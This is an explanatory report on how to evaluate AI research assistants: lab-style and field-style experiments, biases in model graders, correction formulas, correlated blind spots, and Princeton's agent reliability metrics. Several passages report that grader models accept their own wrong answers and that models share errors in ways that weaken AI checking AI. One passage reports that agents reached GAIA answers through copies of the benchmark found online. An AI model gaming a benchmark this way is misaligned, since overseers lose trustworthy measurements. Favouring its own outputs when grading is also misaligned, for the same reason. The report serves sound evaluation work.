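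Lab-style experiments also show where in a project the model stops being useful, which a multiple-choice score would not. In an experiment on quantum entanglement, OpenAI's o1 understood the problem, and GPT-4o found relevant papers that the researcher had not known about. Then o1 got stuck on what to try next, and the researcher had to suggest a direction.

Contamination can affect these experiments too. In another of the five, o1-preview reached the main idea of a prize-winning 2024 paper on saving a model's state during training after just one request. The team ran the experiment in September 2024, after the conference. Before counting the result as reasoning, an evaluator would have to rule out that the model had seen the paper or an earlier version.

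The five experiments took more than 25 hours and 125 requests. Cappello considers such experiments the best way to measure a model's value to science, but they do not scale, and scientists have to repeat them as models improve. Some outputs also need several specialists to judge. When a model proposed a hybrid organism with an inorganic shell that might survive extreme heat, the team needed both a chemist and a biologist to assess it.

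A lab-style experiment with the invented review assistant could take two people one day. One reviewer would use it on a live review while a colleague took notes. The colleague might notice that the reviewer stops opening the PDF files after the first twenty correct values, a fault of the whole system that a test set can't expose.

Field-style experiments collect the requests that researchers make in their own work, without being coached, and score the responses automatically. They cover far more topics and styles of request than a lab-style experiment, but nobody examines each exchange closely.

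### The session of February 28, 2025

Argonne's largest field-style experiment was a one-day event at nine US national laboratories. About 1,500 scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. Cappello counts more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 responses that participants assessed. OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* gives higher figures, with more than 4,000 questions and 20,000 prompts. Neither source explains the difference. Some of it may arise because participants could decide what to share and remove sensitive entries, under the rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025).

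A model then graded the responses on a range of scientific skills. The average was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it barely changed when the team replaced the grading model, GPT-4o, with o1. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average was about 8.1. Both averages describe the same responses, but the first lies 45% of the way up its scale and the second 79%, so it would be a mistake to read either as how often the models were right. Cappello accepts that such experiments are at an early stage and that the team needs to understand scoring better. In June 2026, Cappello and colleagues were still presenting the 2.8 average.

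The participants' reactions were mostly more positive. In Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025), a manager who had been unimpressed by earlier tools was "stunned" by the quality of the results. Kipton Barros, a physicist quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025), found the models valuable for learning about new areas but said that reliability "remains a concern". These impressions, from volunteers after a single day, show that scientists found uses for the models, but they don't provide an error rate.

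In Cappello's tally of which models people used at the laboratories' event, 380 entries are "unclear", so it is safer for other organisations to have software record the version than to ask busy people to do it. The event's rules prevent outside publications from linking results to particular models unless all the participating AI companies agree, so the session is little help to anyone choosing between models. The companies may also train on the collected problems, which could make later models better at science but means the problems can't serve as an unseen test of those companies' models.

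### Why public scores are not enough

Cappello and colleagues observe that, outside mathematics, models do not seem to perform as well in everyday tasks as their benchmark results suggest. This is a reason to run a local test, even though picking the model with the best public score would be much less work. One possible explanation they offer is contamination. Another, which they attribute to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, is that reinforcement learning makes models specialise in narrow kinds of task and generalise less well beyond them.

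Results can differ greatly even between related benchmarks. By June 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI 2, a set of visual puzzles, had risen from under 5% to 85%. On ARC-AGI 3, where a model must work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, leading models scored about 0.5%, while people scored close to 100%. In November 2026, the strongest model still averaged below 50 out of 100 on *TwinLab-Bench*. The most common experimental error of Opus 5.5, a leading model, was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives.

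Even a perfect public benchmark for screening abstracts would use different topics and inclusion criteria from the invented institute's, and it would test the model without the rest of the institute's system. Public scores are still useful for narrowing twenty candidate models down to three, which the institute can then test on its own tasks.

### Guidance for literature reviews

The organisations that publish systematic reviews have reached a similar position. Their main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). People from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and ICASR (an international group that works on automating reviews) began the project, and more than 30 authors from other organisations later joined.

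Cochrane reports that the project released an updated set of three papers in June 2025. The first makes recommendations for everyone involved, from developers to publishers. The second is about building and evaluating tools. According to ICASR, it treats validation as a separate phase from building, covers what to consider at each phase of a review, and includes accuracy measures and how to report an evaluation. The third helps review teams choose a tool. They should ask whether any tool suits their needs, whether they have the resources to use it, and whether it is "validated and appropriate".

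A validated tool can still be inappropriate for a team's task, for example if its vendor tested it thoroughly on drug trials but the team is reviewing research on classroom teaching.

Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence support RAISE. Under their position, reposted by HIFA as *Joint statement on responsible use of artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis*, authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They must also report any use in which AI makes or suggests judgements, and ensure that people oversee it. Cochrane holds its authors accountable for the final content and asks them to justify using AI.

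How much evidence is enough remains unsettled. When members of the project presented RAISE at the National Academies, their agenda included the question of what counts as "acceptable validation". An institute with a written requirement and a test set can at least state in the methods section of a review which version of the system it used, how many relevant abstracts the test included, what share of them the system found, and which topics the test covered.

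Human oversight can't replace that evidence. Suppose the hypothetical assistant misses two relevant abstracts, and a reviewer rereads a random 100 of the 850 it excluded. The reviewer has only about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the two.

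## Scoring answers with programs, people and other models

Once an institute has a test set, it needs a grader to mark each output right or wrong. The grader can be a program, a person or another model, and its mistakes affect the measured error rate. If a grader misses half of a tool's errors and never marks a correct output wrong, the measured error rate is half the true rate.

### Choosing a grader

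| Grader | Suits | Cost of 1,000 marks | Speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Exact answers, valid formats, code that runs, citations that exist | Almost nothing once written | Thousands a second | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form; accepts wrong answers that pass the check |
| Expert | Questions of judgement | About $3,000 | 20 an hour | Slips when tired; disagrees with other experts |
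| Model | Large numbers of open answers | $0.30 to $7 | 3 to 6 seconds each | Reacts to tone, length or order; misses errors that other models also make |

The expert's figures assume three minutes per mark at $60 an hour. The model's figures come from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), in which five general-purpose models from 2026 compared pairs of answers. A model that must read a whole paper for each mark costs more.

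Programs should do as much of the marking as they can. For the invented review assistant, a program can check that every sample size is a whole number, that every confidence interval contains its estimate, and that every citation leads to a real paper. It can also compare extracted values with the reference answers, but it has to compare them as numbers, because a text comparison will mark 0.5 wrong when the reference answer is 0.50. If a task has several right answers, a program may still be able to check an output against rules. Lu, Teehan and colleagues marked Sudoku solutions this way in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025).

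Programs can't judge meaning, however. Analysis code can run and still apply the wrong statistical test, and a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend running fixed checks first and judging meaning only where necessary.

Experts can judge whether a summary misrepresents a study, but they often disagree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used six datasets in which several people had rated the same essays, dialogues or answers. One rater gave the same mark as the rounded average of the others in only 51% to 73% of cases, depending on the dataset. When people disagree this often, a mismatch between a model's marks and theirs may come from the human marks, so the institute has to settle disputes among its experts before it treats a mismatch as the model's error.

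A model grader receives instructions, the output and, ideally, the reference answer, and returns a verdict. Most of the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study gave lower marks than people did, possibly because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. An institute should put such conventions in the grader's instructions.

In 2026 several companies released typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues found that a general-purpose model typically costs 37 times as much per verdict as a typed model and takes six times as long. Both were about equally accurate on unaltered questions, but the typed models were more easily biased.

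### What biases a model grader

To find a bias, testers change something that should not affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change. Lukassen and colleagues did this with 15 graders and subtracted the changes that occur when they send the same request again.

The best-known bias in models that compare answers is favouring an answer because of its position. When the two answers swapped places, two models from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance. The general-purpose models of 2026 changed at most 6, but one typed decision model changed 24. Repeating a request in the same order doesn't expose this bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports that Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts while favouring one position by about 69% to 31%. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes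 the effect but doubles the number of requests.

The evidence on how an answer's length affects graders is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of 21 graders. But a grader that shows no such correlation across ordinary answers can still react to padding. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five general-purpose models of 2026 marked it down too often. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. An institute therefore can't assume either way whether its grader favours long answers.

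Tone had the largest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. Adding an invented citation to the better answer cut accuracy from 66% to 41%. Marking down an answer for a fake citation may be reasonable, and nobody has yet repeated the test with real citations. This matters for research tools because their outputs are full of citations.

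Models may also favour their own outputs, which researchers call self-preference. The effect varies from model to model, according to *Judging the Judges*. In a stricter test described in *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. Hiding which model wrote an answer is therefore not enough to prevent self-preference, and an institute should choose a grader from a different developer than the model it is testing.

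Some of these biases hardly affect the grading of the invented review assistant's extractions, because the grader checks one number against one reference answer and there are no competing answers whose order could be swapped. They matter more if the institute uses a grader to judge which of two versions writes better summaries.

Model graders' agreement with people varies just as much. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same winner as ordinary users in 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. Norman and colleagues' 21 graders agreed with experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons in one benchmark, and with the reference answers on 65% to 96% in another. Measured by agreement beyond chance, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the first benchmark and twentieth on the second, so an institute can't tell from such rankings how well a grader will do on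 its own papers.

### Validating a grader step by step

The institute first draws a random sample of outputs from the system it wants to test. Experts mark them without seeing the grader's verdicts, and settle disputes as they did for the reference answers. The grader marks the same outputs, and the institute counts the four possible combinations. For 2,000 values extracted by the invented review assistant, the counts might be:

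| | Grader flags an error | Grader passes the value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: wrong | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Experts: right | 97 | 1,843 | 1,940 |
| Total | 145 | 1,855 | 2,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong values that the grader flags, here 48 of 60, or 80%. Specificity is the share of right values that it passes, here 1,843 of 1,940, or 95%. The false alarm rate is the remaining 5%.

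The grader agrees with the experts on 94.6% of the values. That sounds good, but a grader that never flagged anything would agree with them on 97%. Cohen's kappa, used earlier to compare two experts, exposes this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts call 3% of the values wrong and the grader calls 7.25% wrong, so chance agreement is 0.03 × 0.0725 + 0.97 × 0.9275, or 90.2%, and kappa is about 0.44. The grader that never flags anything has a kappa of zero. Rao and Callison-Burch found this problem in a real set of chatbot replies, where giving every reply the same mark would have matched the human label 60% of the time, while three general-purpose models matched it 39% to 55% of the time.

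Norman and colleagues recommend treating kappa as the main result. In their first benchmark, the grader with the highest kappa agreed with experts on 85% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on evenly split verdicts would give a kappa of about 0.7. Part of the gap is probably because the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that experts called a tie.

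Kappa also depends on how common errors are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the invented grader would have a kappa of 0.77 if 30% of the values were wrong instead of 3%. An institute should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well.

Because errors are rare, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many the grader catches. Experts need 100 hours to mark 2,000 values at three minutes each. If they can mark only 400, the sample will contain about 12 wrong values. If the grader catches 10 of those, its true sensitivity could be between about 55% and 95%. Planting errors would supply more cases, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

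The institute has to repeat the validation whenever the grader or the tested system changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers reversed 32% of one small model's verdicts but only 12% to 15% of those from a stronger family. A new grader can therefore change a tool's score even when the tool has not changed. Checking a new grader takes little work, because it can be run on outputs that experts have already marked. A new version of the tested system makes new errors, so experts have to mark a new sample of its outputs.

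### Correcting the measured error rate

Suppose the validated grader marks 10,000 values from the invented assistant, of which 300 are wrong. It flags 240 of the wrong values. It also flags 5% of the 9,700 correct values, which is 485. In total it flags 725 values, or 7.25%, and about two thirds of those flags are false. An institute that reported 7.25% as the error rate would be reporting more than twice the true rate of 3%.

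The flagged rate is the sum of two parts:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75, or 3%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the 725 flags are false.

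The correction fails if the grader is poor. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader flags right and wrong values equally often, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result.

The correction is also unreliable when errors are rare, even with a good grader. The 2,000 expert marks above measure specificity to within about one percentage point. The same flagged rate implies a true error rate of 1.7% if specificity is 94%, and 4.3% if it is 96%. A flagged rate of 4% would give a negative estimate, which means that the assumed specificity is too low or the batch happened to contain few false alarms.

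The correction also fails if the institute measures sensitivity and specificity on one system and applies them to another where they differ. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays valid when the error rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity do not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where they differ between models. One grader marked two models' answers to biology questions and was much better at spotting errors by Qwen 2.5 than by Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but it appeared 13 points less accurate in the raw marks and 33 points less accurate after correction with shared values for sensitivity and specificity.

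Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting any corrected comparison. If the values are low or differ widely, evaluators should make weaker claims instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

### Combining a few expert marks with many model marks

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the experts' marks and uses the model's marks to adjust them. Suppose experts check a random 400 of the 10,000 values and find 14 wrong, or 3.5%. The model flagged 9.25% of those 400 but only 7.25% of the whole batch, so the sample probably contained more errors than usual. The institute should therefore lower the experts' figure somewhat:

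estimate = experts' rate in the sample + weight × (flagged rate in the batch − flagged rate in the sample)

The best weight depends on how well the model's marks predict the experts' marks. For this grader it is about 0.32, so the estimate is 3.5% − 0.32 × 2 points, or about 2.9%. If the model's marks did not predict the experts' marks at all, the best weight would be zero and the estimate would be the experts' figure of 3.5%.

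Unlike the correction formula, this method doesn't need separate values for sensitivity and specificity. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the grader is biased. But experts must mark a random sample of the same batch. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the error rate differs between the expert sample and the batch, so an institute can't reuse last year's marks.

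The reduction in expert marking can be modest. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of expert marks needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the expert's and the grader's marks. For the invented grader that is 24%, so 400 expert marks combined with the grader's marks give about as much precision as 530 expert marks alone.

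*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends a simpler start, which is to use the model's marks to decide what the experts look at. The institute could send the experts 125 flagged and 275 unflagged values, then weight the two error rates by 7.25% and 92.75%, the shares of flagged and unflagged values in the batch. For the invented assistant, the same 400 expert marks give very different precision:

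| Use of 400 expert marks | 95% margin around a true rate of 3% |
|---|---|
| Measure sensitivity and specificity, then correct the flagged rate | ±3.0 points |
| Count the errors in a random sample | ±1.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 points |
| Check more of the flagged values, then reweight | ±1.1 points |

The last margin is only approximate, because the experts will find just one or two errors among the unflagged values. Even so, the corrected result is less precise here than one that ignores the model. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven real graders on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons. With correction, none gave a more precise result than the same number of human marks alone, although one did on an easier benchmark. The model helps most when about half the outputs are right, whereas the invented assistant is right 97% of the time. The correction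 is more useful for later batches from the same system, when the institute has no new expert marks. For example, if the error rate doubled to 6%, the flagged rate would rise from 7.25% to 9.5%.

### Do models share blind spots?

A common objection to model graders is that one model will miss another's errors. If both misread the same kind of table, the grader marks the wrong value correct and nobody rechecks it.

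Good evidence shows that models' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, from which Kohli calculated that the nine models carry as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent voters. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but that would not make the models' votes more independent.

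Confident errors overlap even more. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on the errors one typed decision model was most confident about, general-purpose models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with 50% expected if errors were independent. Passing uncertain verdicts to a second model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, so it is better to send those verdicts to a person.

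The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The second also finds that models from the same developer share more mistakes.

Using another developer's model to check answers helps, but researchers disagree about how much. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models and found that results improved more when a model from a different family checked the answers than when a model checked its own, with the largest gains in maths and logic. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

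Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a much smaller benefit. They applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models to read each model's verdicts on factual claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

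If two graders each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is p² + r × p(1 − p). With p at 20%, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces these shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving p to 10% reduces them to 4.2%, even with r at 0.36. An accurate grader is therefore more useful than an unrelated one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that in difficult mathematics, a weaker model failed to identify errors in stronger models' work.

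Checking can still be useful when models share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 grader configurations, used to label products for online shops, were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but together still outperformed each individual grader. Kohli's panel, however, did no better than its best member. A model can also have an advantage when checking the work of the same kind of model. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the checker can concentrate on one claim, look up the source again and follow a list of past mistakes, while the first attempt may not have done any of these.

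An institute should measure how much the blind spots of a model and its grader overlap. If the invented assistant and its grader share a blind spot, the grader's measured sensitivity to the assistant's real errors will be low, provided that experts mark a random sample of what the grader passes as well as what it flags. The surrounding software can also cause blind spots. If the PDF converter drops a minus sign and the grader reads the converted text, even a perfect grader will pass the wrong value, so the grader should read the original page.

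## Repeating runs and changing the conditions

Even a perfect grader marks only the output it is given, and another run on the same paper may produce a different output. Evaluators repeat runs to find out how often that happens. They also reword requests and make tools fail to see how much the results depend on the conditions.

### Success once and success every time

Suppose the hypothetical review assistant has a 90% chance of extracting a particular sample size correctly on each run, independently of its other runs. An evaluator who tests it once will probably record the task as solved. But over five runs, the chance that all succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%.

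Researchers write pass@k for success in at least one of k tries and pass^k for success in all k. Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the correct attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. A tool that extracts data such as sample sizes from papers needs a high pass^k, because nobody can tell which answer is correct without opening the paper.

Repeated runs separate the two invented tools that each got 900 of 1,000 papers right:

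| Tool | One run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on the same 100 scanned papers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails on one paper in ten at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

As the table shows, an evaluator can't work out pass^k from average accuracy. It has to come from repeated runs of each task, averaged over the tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, estimate it from n runs, of which c were correct, by counting the ways to choose k runs:

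pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c correct runs) / (ways to choose k of all n runs)

If five of six runs were correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average.

### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose twelve metrics for tool-using AI agents. They group the metrics into four dimensions that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

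| Dimension | Metric | What evaluators do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Run each task several times and find its success rate, p | Mean of (2p − 1)² |
| | Types of action | Compare how often each action occurs in each pair of runs | 1 − mean difference (Jensen–Shannon divergence) |
| | Order of actions | Count the edits that turn one run's sequence into another's, and divide by the longer length | 1 − mean result |
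| | Resources | Record cost, time and calls, and divide each standard deviation by its mean | exp(−mean result) |
| Robustness | Faults | Make tools fail | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | Change data formats and tool interfaces | Same ratio |
| | Wording | Paraphrase the instructions | Same ratio |
| Predictability | Calibration | Group tasks by the agent's stated confidence | 1 − mean gap between confidence and accuracy |
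| | Discrimination | Pair every success with every failure | Share of pairs in which the success has higher confidence |
| | Brier score | Compare confidence c with outcome y, which is 1 or 0 | 1 − mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Check each run against a list of rules | Share of tasks with no violation |
| | Harm | Rate each offending task's worst violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 | 1 − mean rating |

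The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of the results. A task with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². One failure in five runs (p = 0.8) lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.36, and two failures (p = 0.6) lower it to 0.04.

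An earlier preprint calculated this metric wrongly. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, the old formula overestimated the variance and so gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. The 2026 ICML conference version uses the corrected formula, so its scores are not comparable with the preprint's.

Even the corrected score makes a tool look better than it is when there are few runs. A task that the tool completes half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and the task's average score over five runs is 0.2. Evaluators should compare tools only on the same number of runs.

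Failing the same tasks on every run also raises a model's outcome consistency, so the score is meaningful only alongside accuracy. On tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024 had an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* gives that model's accuracy as 60.3%, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.80.

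One of the two metrics for actions compares their types, and the other compares their order. Suppose the invented assistant searches, opens a paper and extracts a value on one run, but opens the paper before searching on the next. The types of action match, so they score 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps, so the order scores 0.33. An auditor who has to retrace the assistant's steps may care about this difference, but the framework allows somebody who needs only the extracted value to leave both metrics out.

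When a tool is already accurate, its robustness score can make a large rise in errors look small. If rewording lowers the invented assistant's accuracy from 97% to 92%, its score is 0.95, but its error rate has risen from 3% to 8%. An institute should look at the change in the error rate as well as the score.

To measure predictability, the Princeton researchers ask the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration and discrimination measure different properties of these ratings. Suppose the invented assistant gives every value a confidence of 97%, and 97% of the values are right. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.97, but the institute can't use its confidence to decide which values to check. That requires discrimination, meaning that wrong values tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Experts have marked 2,000 of the assistant's values and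 found 60 wrong. If the 200 values with the lowest confidence included 30 of the wrong ones, a person could catch half the errors by checking a tenth of the values.

The safety score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracts the product from 1. The overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions, using only the Brier score for predictability. It leaves out safety because good average behaviour can hide a rare disaster. However, the safety score is itself an average. A tool that commits a medium violation on 2% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that deletes a dataset on 1% of them. It is safer to look at compliance and harm separately and to read the worst cases in full.

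### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which they browse the web, read files and run code to answer questions, and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.

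The team ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, imitating the typos and abbreviations of real users. In separate runs, the team changed the format of data and tool interfaces, or made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2. The simulated faults were mostly timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors.

Overall, reliability improved only slightly in about two years, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench but barely on GAIA, which is closer to research work because its tasks are open-ended and involve searching and reading documents. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

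Consistency was among the weakest dimensions. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Consistency also varied with the type of task. GPT-5.5 has a consistency of 0.84 on tau-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

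Most agents coped well with faults and format changes, but rewording the instructions reduced accuracy. One agent in Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* kept all of its accuracy when tools failed but only 70% of it when the instructions were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern counterintuitive. It may be partly explained by a mild fault test. In the code they outline, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of cases, so if faults are injected into 20% of calls, an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

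The rewording test also has a weakness, because a paraphrase can change how hard a task is. One GAIA-style question in the protocol asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. GPT-4o's paraphrase asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other paraphrases could accidentally make a task harder, so a person should check them.

On predictability, recent models were better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models were the best calibrated. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it solved from those it failed, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on tau-bench, most models discriminated no better than chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An institute shouldn't use a tool's stated confidence to decide what to check until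 it has tested, on its own papers, whether that confidence predicts correct answers.

Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on tau-bench was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare. GPT-4o judged the violations, so these results depend on its reliability as a grader.

Faults in the test can distort all of these scores. When the team dropped the 24 flawed tau-bench tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because an agent that confidently gives a right answer looks overconfident if the reference answer is wrong. On GAIA, the team found and closed three ways agents could reach the answers, including copies of the benchmark online. It also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The agents would have failed those tasks the same way on every run, which would have given them perfect scores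 for consistency.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each. It uses 26 tau-bench tasks, so a single task changes the accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The trend across many models is therefore better evidence than the ranking of any two. The dashboard still lists the same 15 agents, although several generations of models have appeared since.

### Does greater capability make these metrics redundant?

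Two models with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are, so accuracy alone doesn't measure reliability. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model might not need a separate reliability measure, because it would also be consistent and complete confidence in its answers would always be justified. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

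Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, that an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

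*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests newer models. Its 544 questions are short and mostly easy for people. One task, for example, is to count the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers gave each of 18 models every question six times, without tools.

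The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, with an average of 96.9%. Requiring a correct answer to the same question in all four runs lowered the average only to 95.5%. Requiring this for all four questions in a family lowered it to 85.8%, so most of the fall came from the variants.

This partly supports the objection. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% on four repeats, so its answers hardly varied from run to run, and it mostly missed the same questions each time. Weaker models were less consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7% on a single try to 52.6% on four repeats, and to 18.6% for whole families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall for families came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

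The fall from 95.5% to 85.8% doesn't prove that small changes in wording confuse the best models. If a model had a 95.5% chance of passing each of four unrelated questions, it would pass all four 83% of the time, close to the actual result. Failing one variant in a family only weakly predicted failing the others, but different models often failed the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models did so, and running a second model would have been a poor check on the first.

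The 86% figure is also not an estimate of success in ordinary work, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People were right 90.8% of the time on a single try at the original questions, but nobody measured how they did on repeats or variants.

Even small error rates add up in longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 97.8% of the time, it would complete 20 independent steps without an error only 64% of the time. On present evidence, better models reduce the need for repeated runs on short questions, but an institute still needs repeated runs for work that takes many steps.

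Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position. Extraction tools that read scanned tables and graphs depend on the same abilities. More reasoning helped little on visual tasks. When the team lowered the reasoning setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, the model's score for whole families fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. An institute that lowers this setting to save money should repeat its tests, and one that raises it shouldn't expect much improvement on scans.

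### A first test on a small budget

The invented institute can't afford twelve metrics, but it can learn a good deal from about 700 runs:

| Order | Test | Runs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 100 relevant abstracts and 50 papers three times with nothing changed | 450 | Decisions or values that differ between runs |
| 2 | Run the same abstracts with two rewordings of the inclusion criteria | 200 | More changes than the repeats produced |
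| 3 | Run 30 of the papers again as scans | 30 | Values that differ from those in the original files |
| 4 | Cause four kinds of tool failure on ten papers each | 40 | Outputs that look normal |

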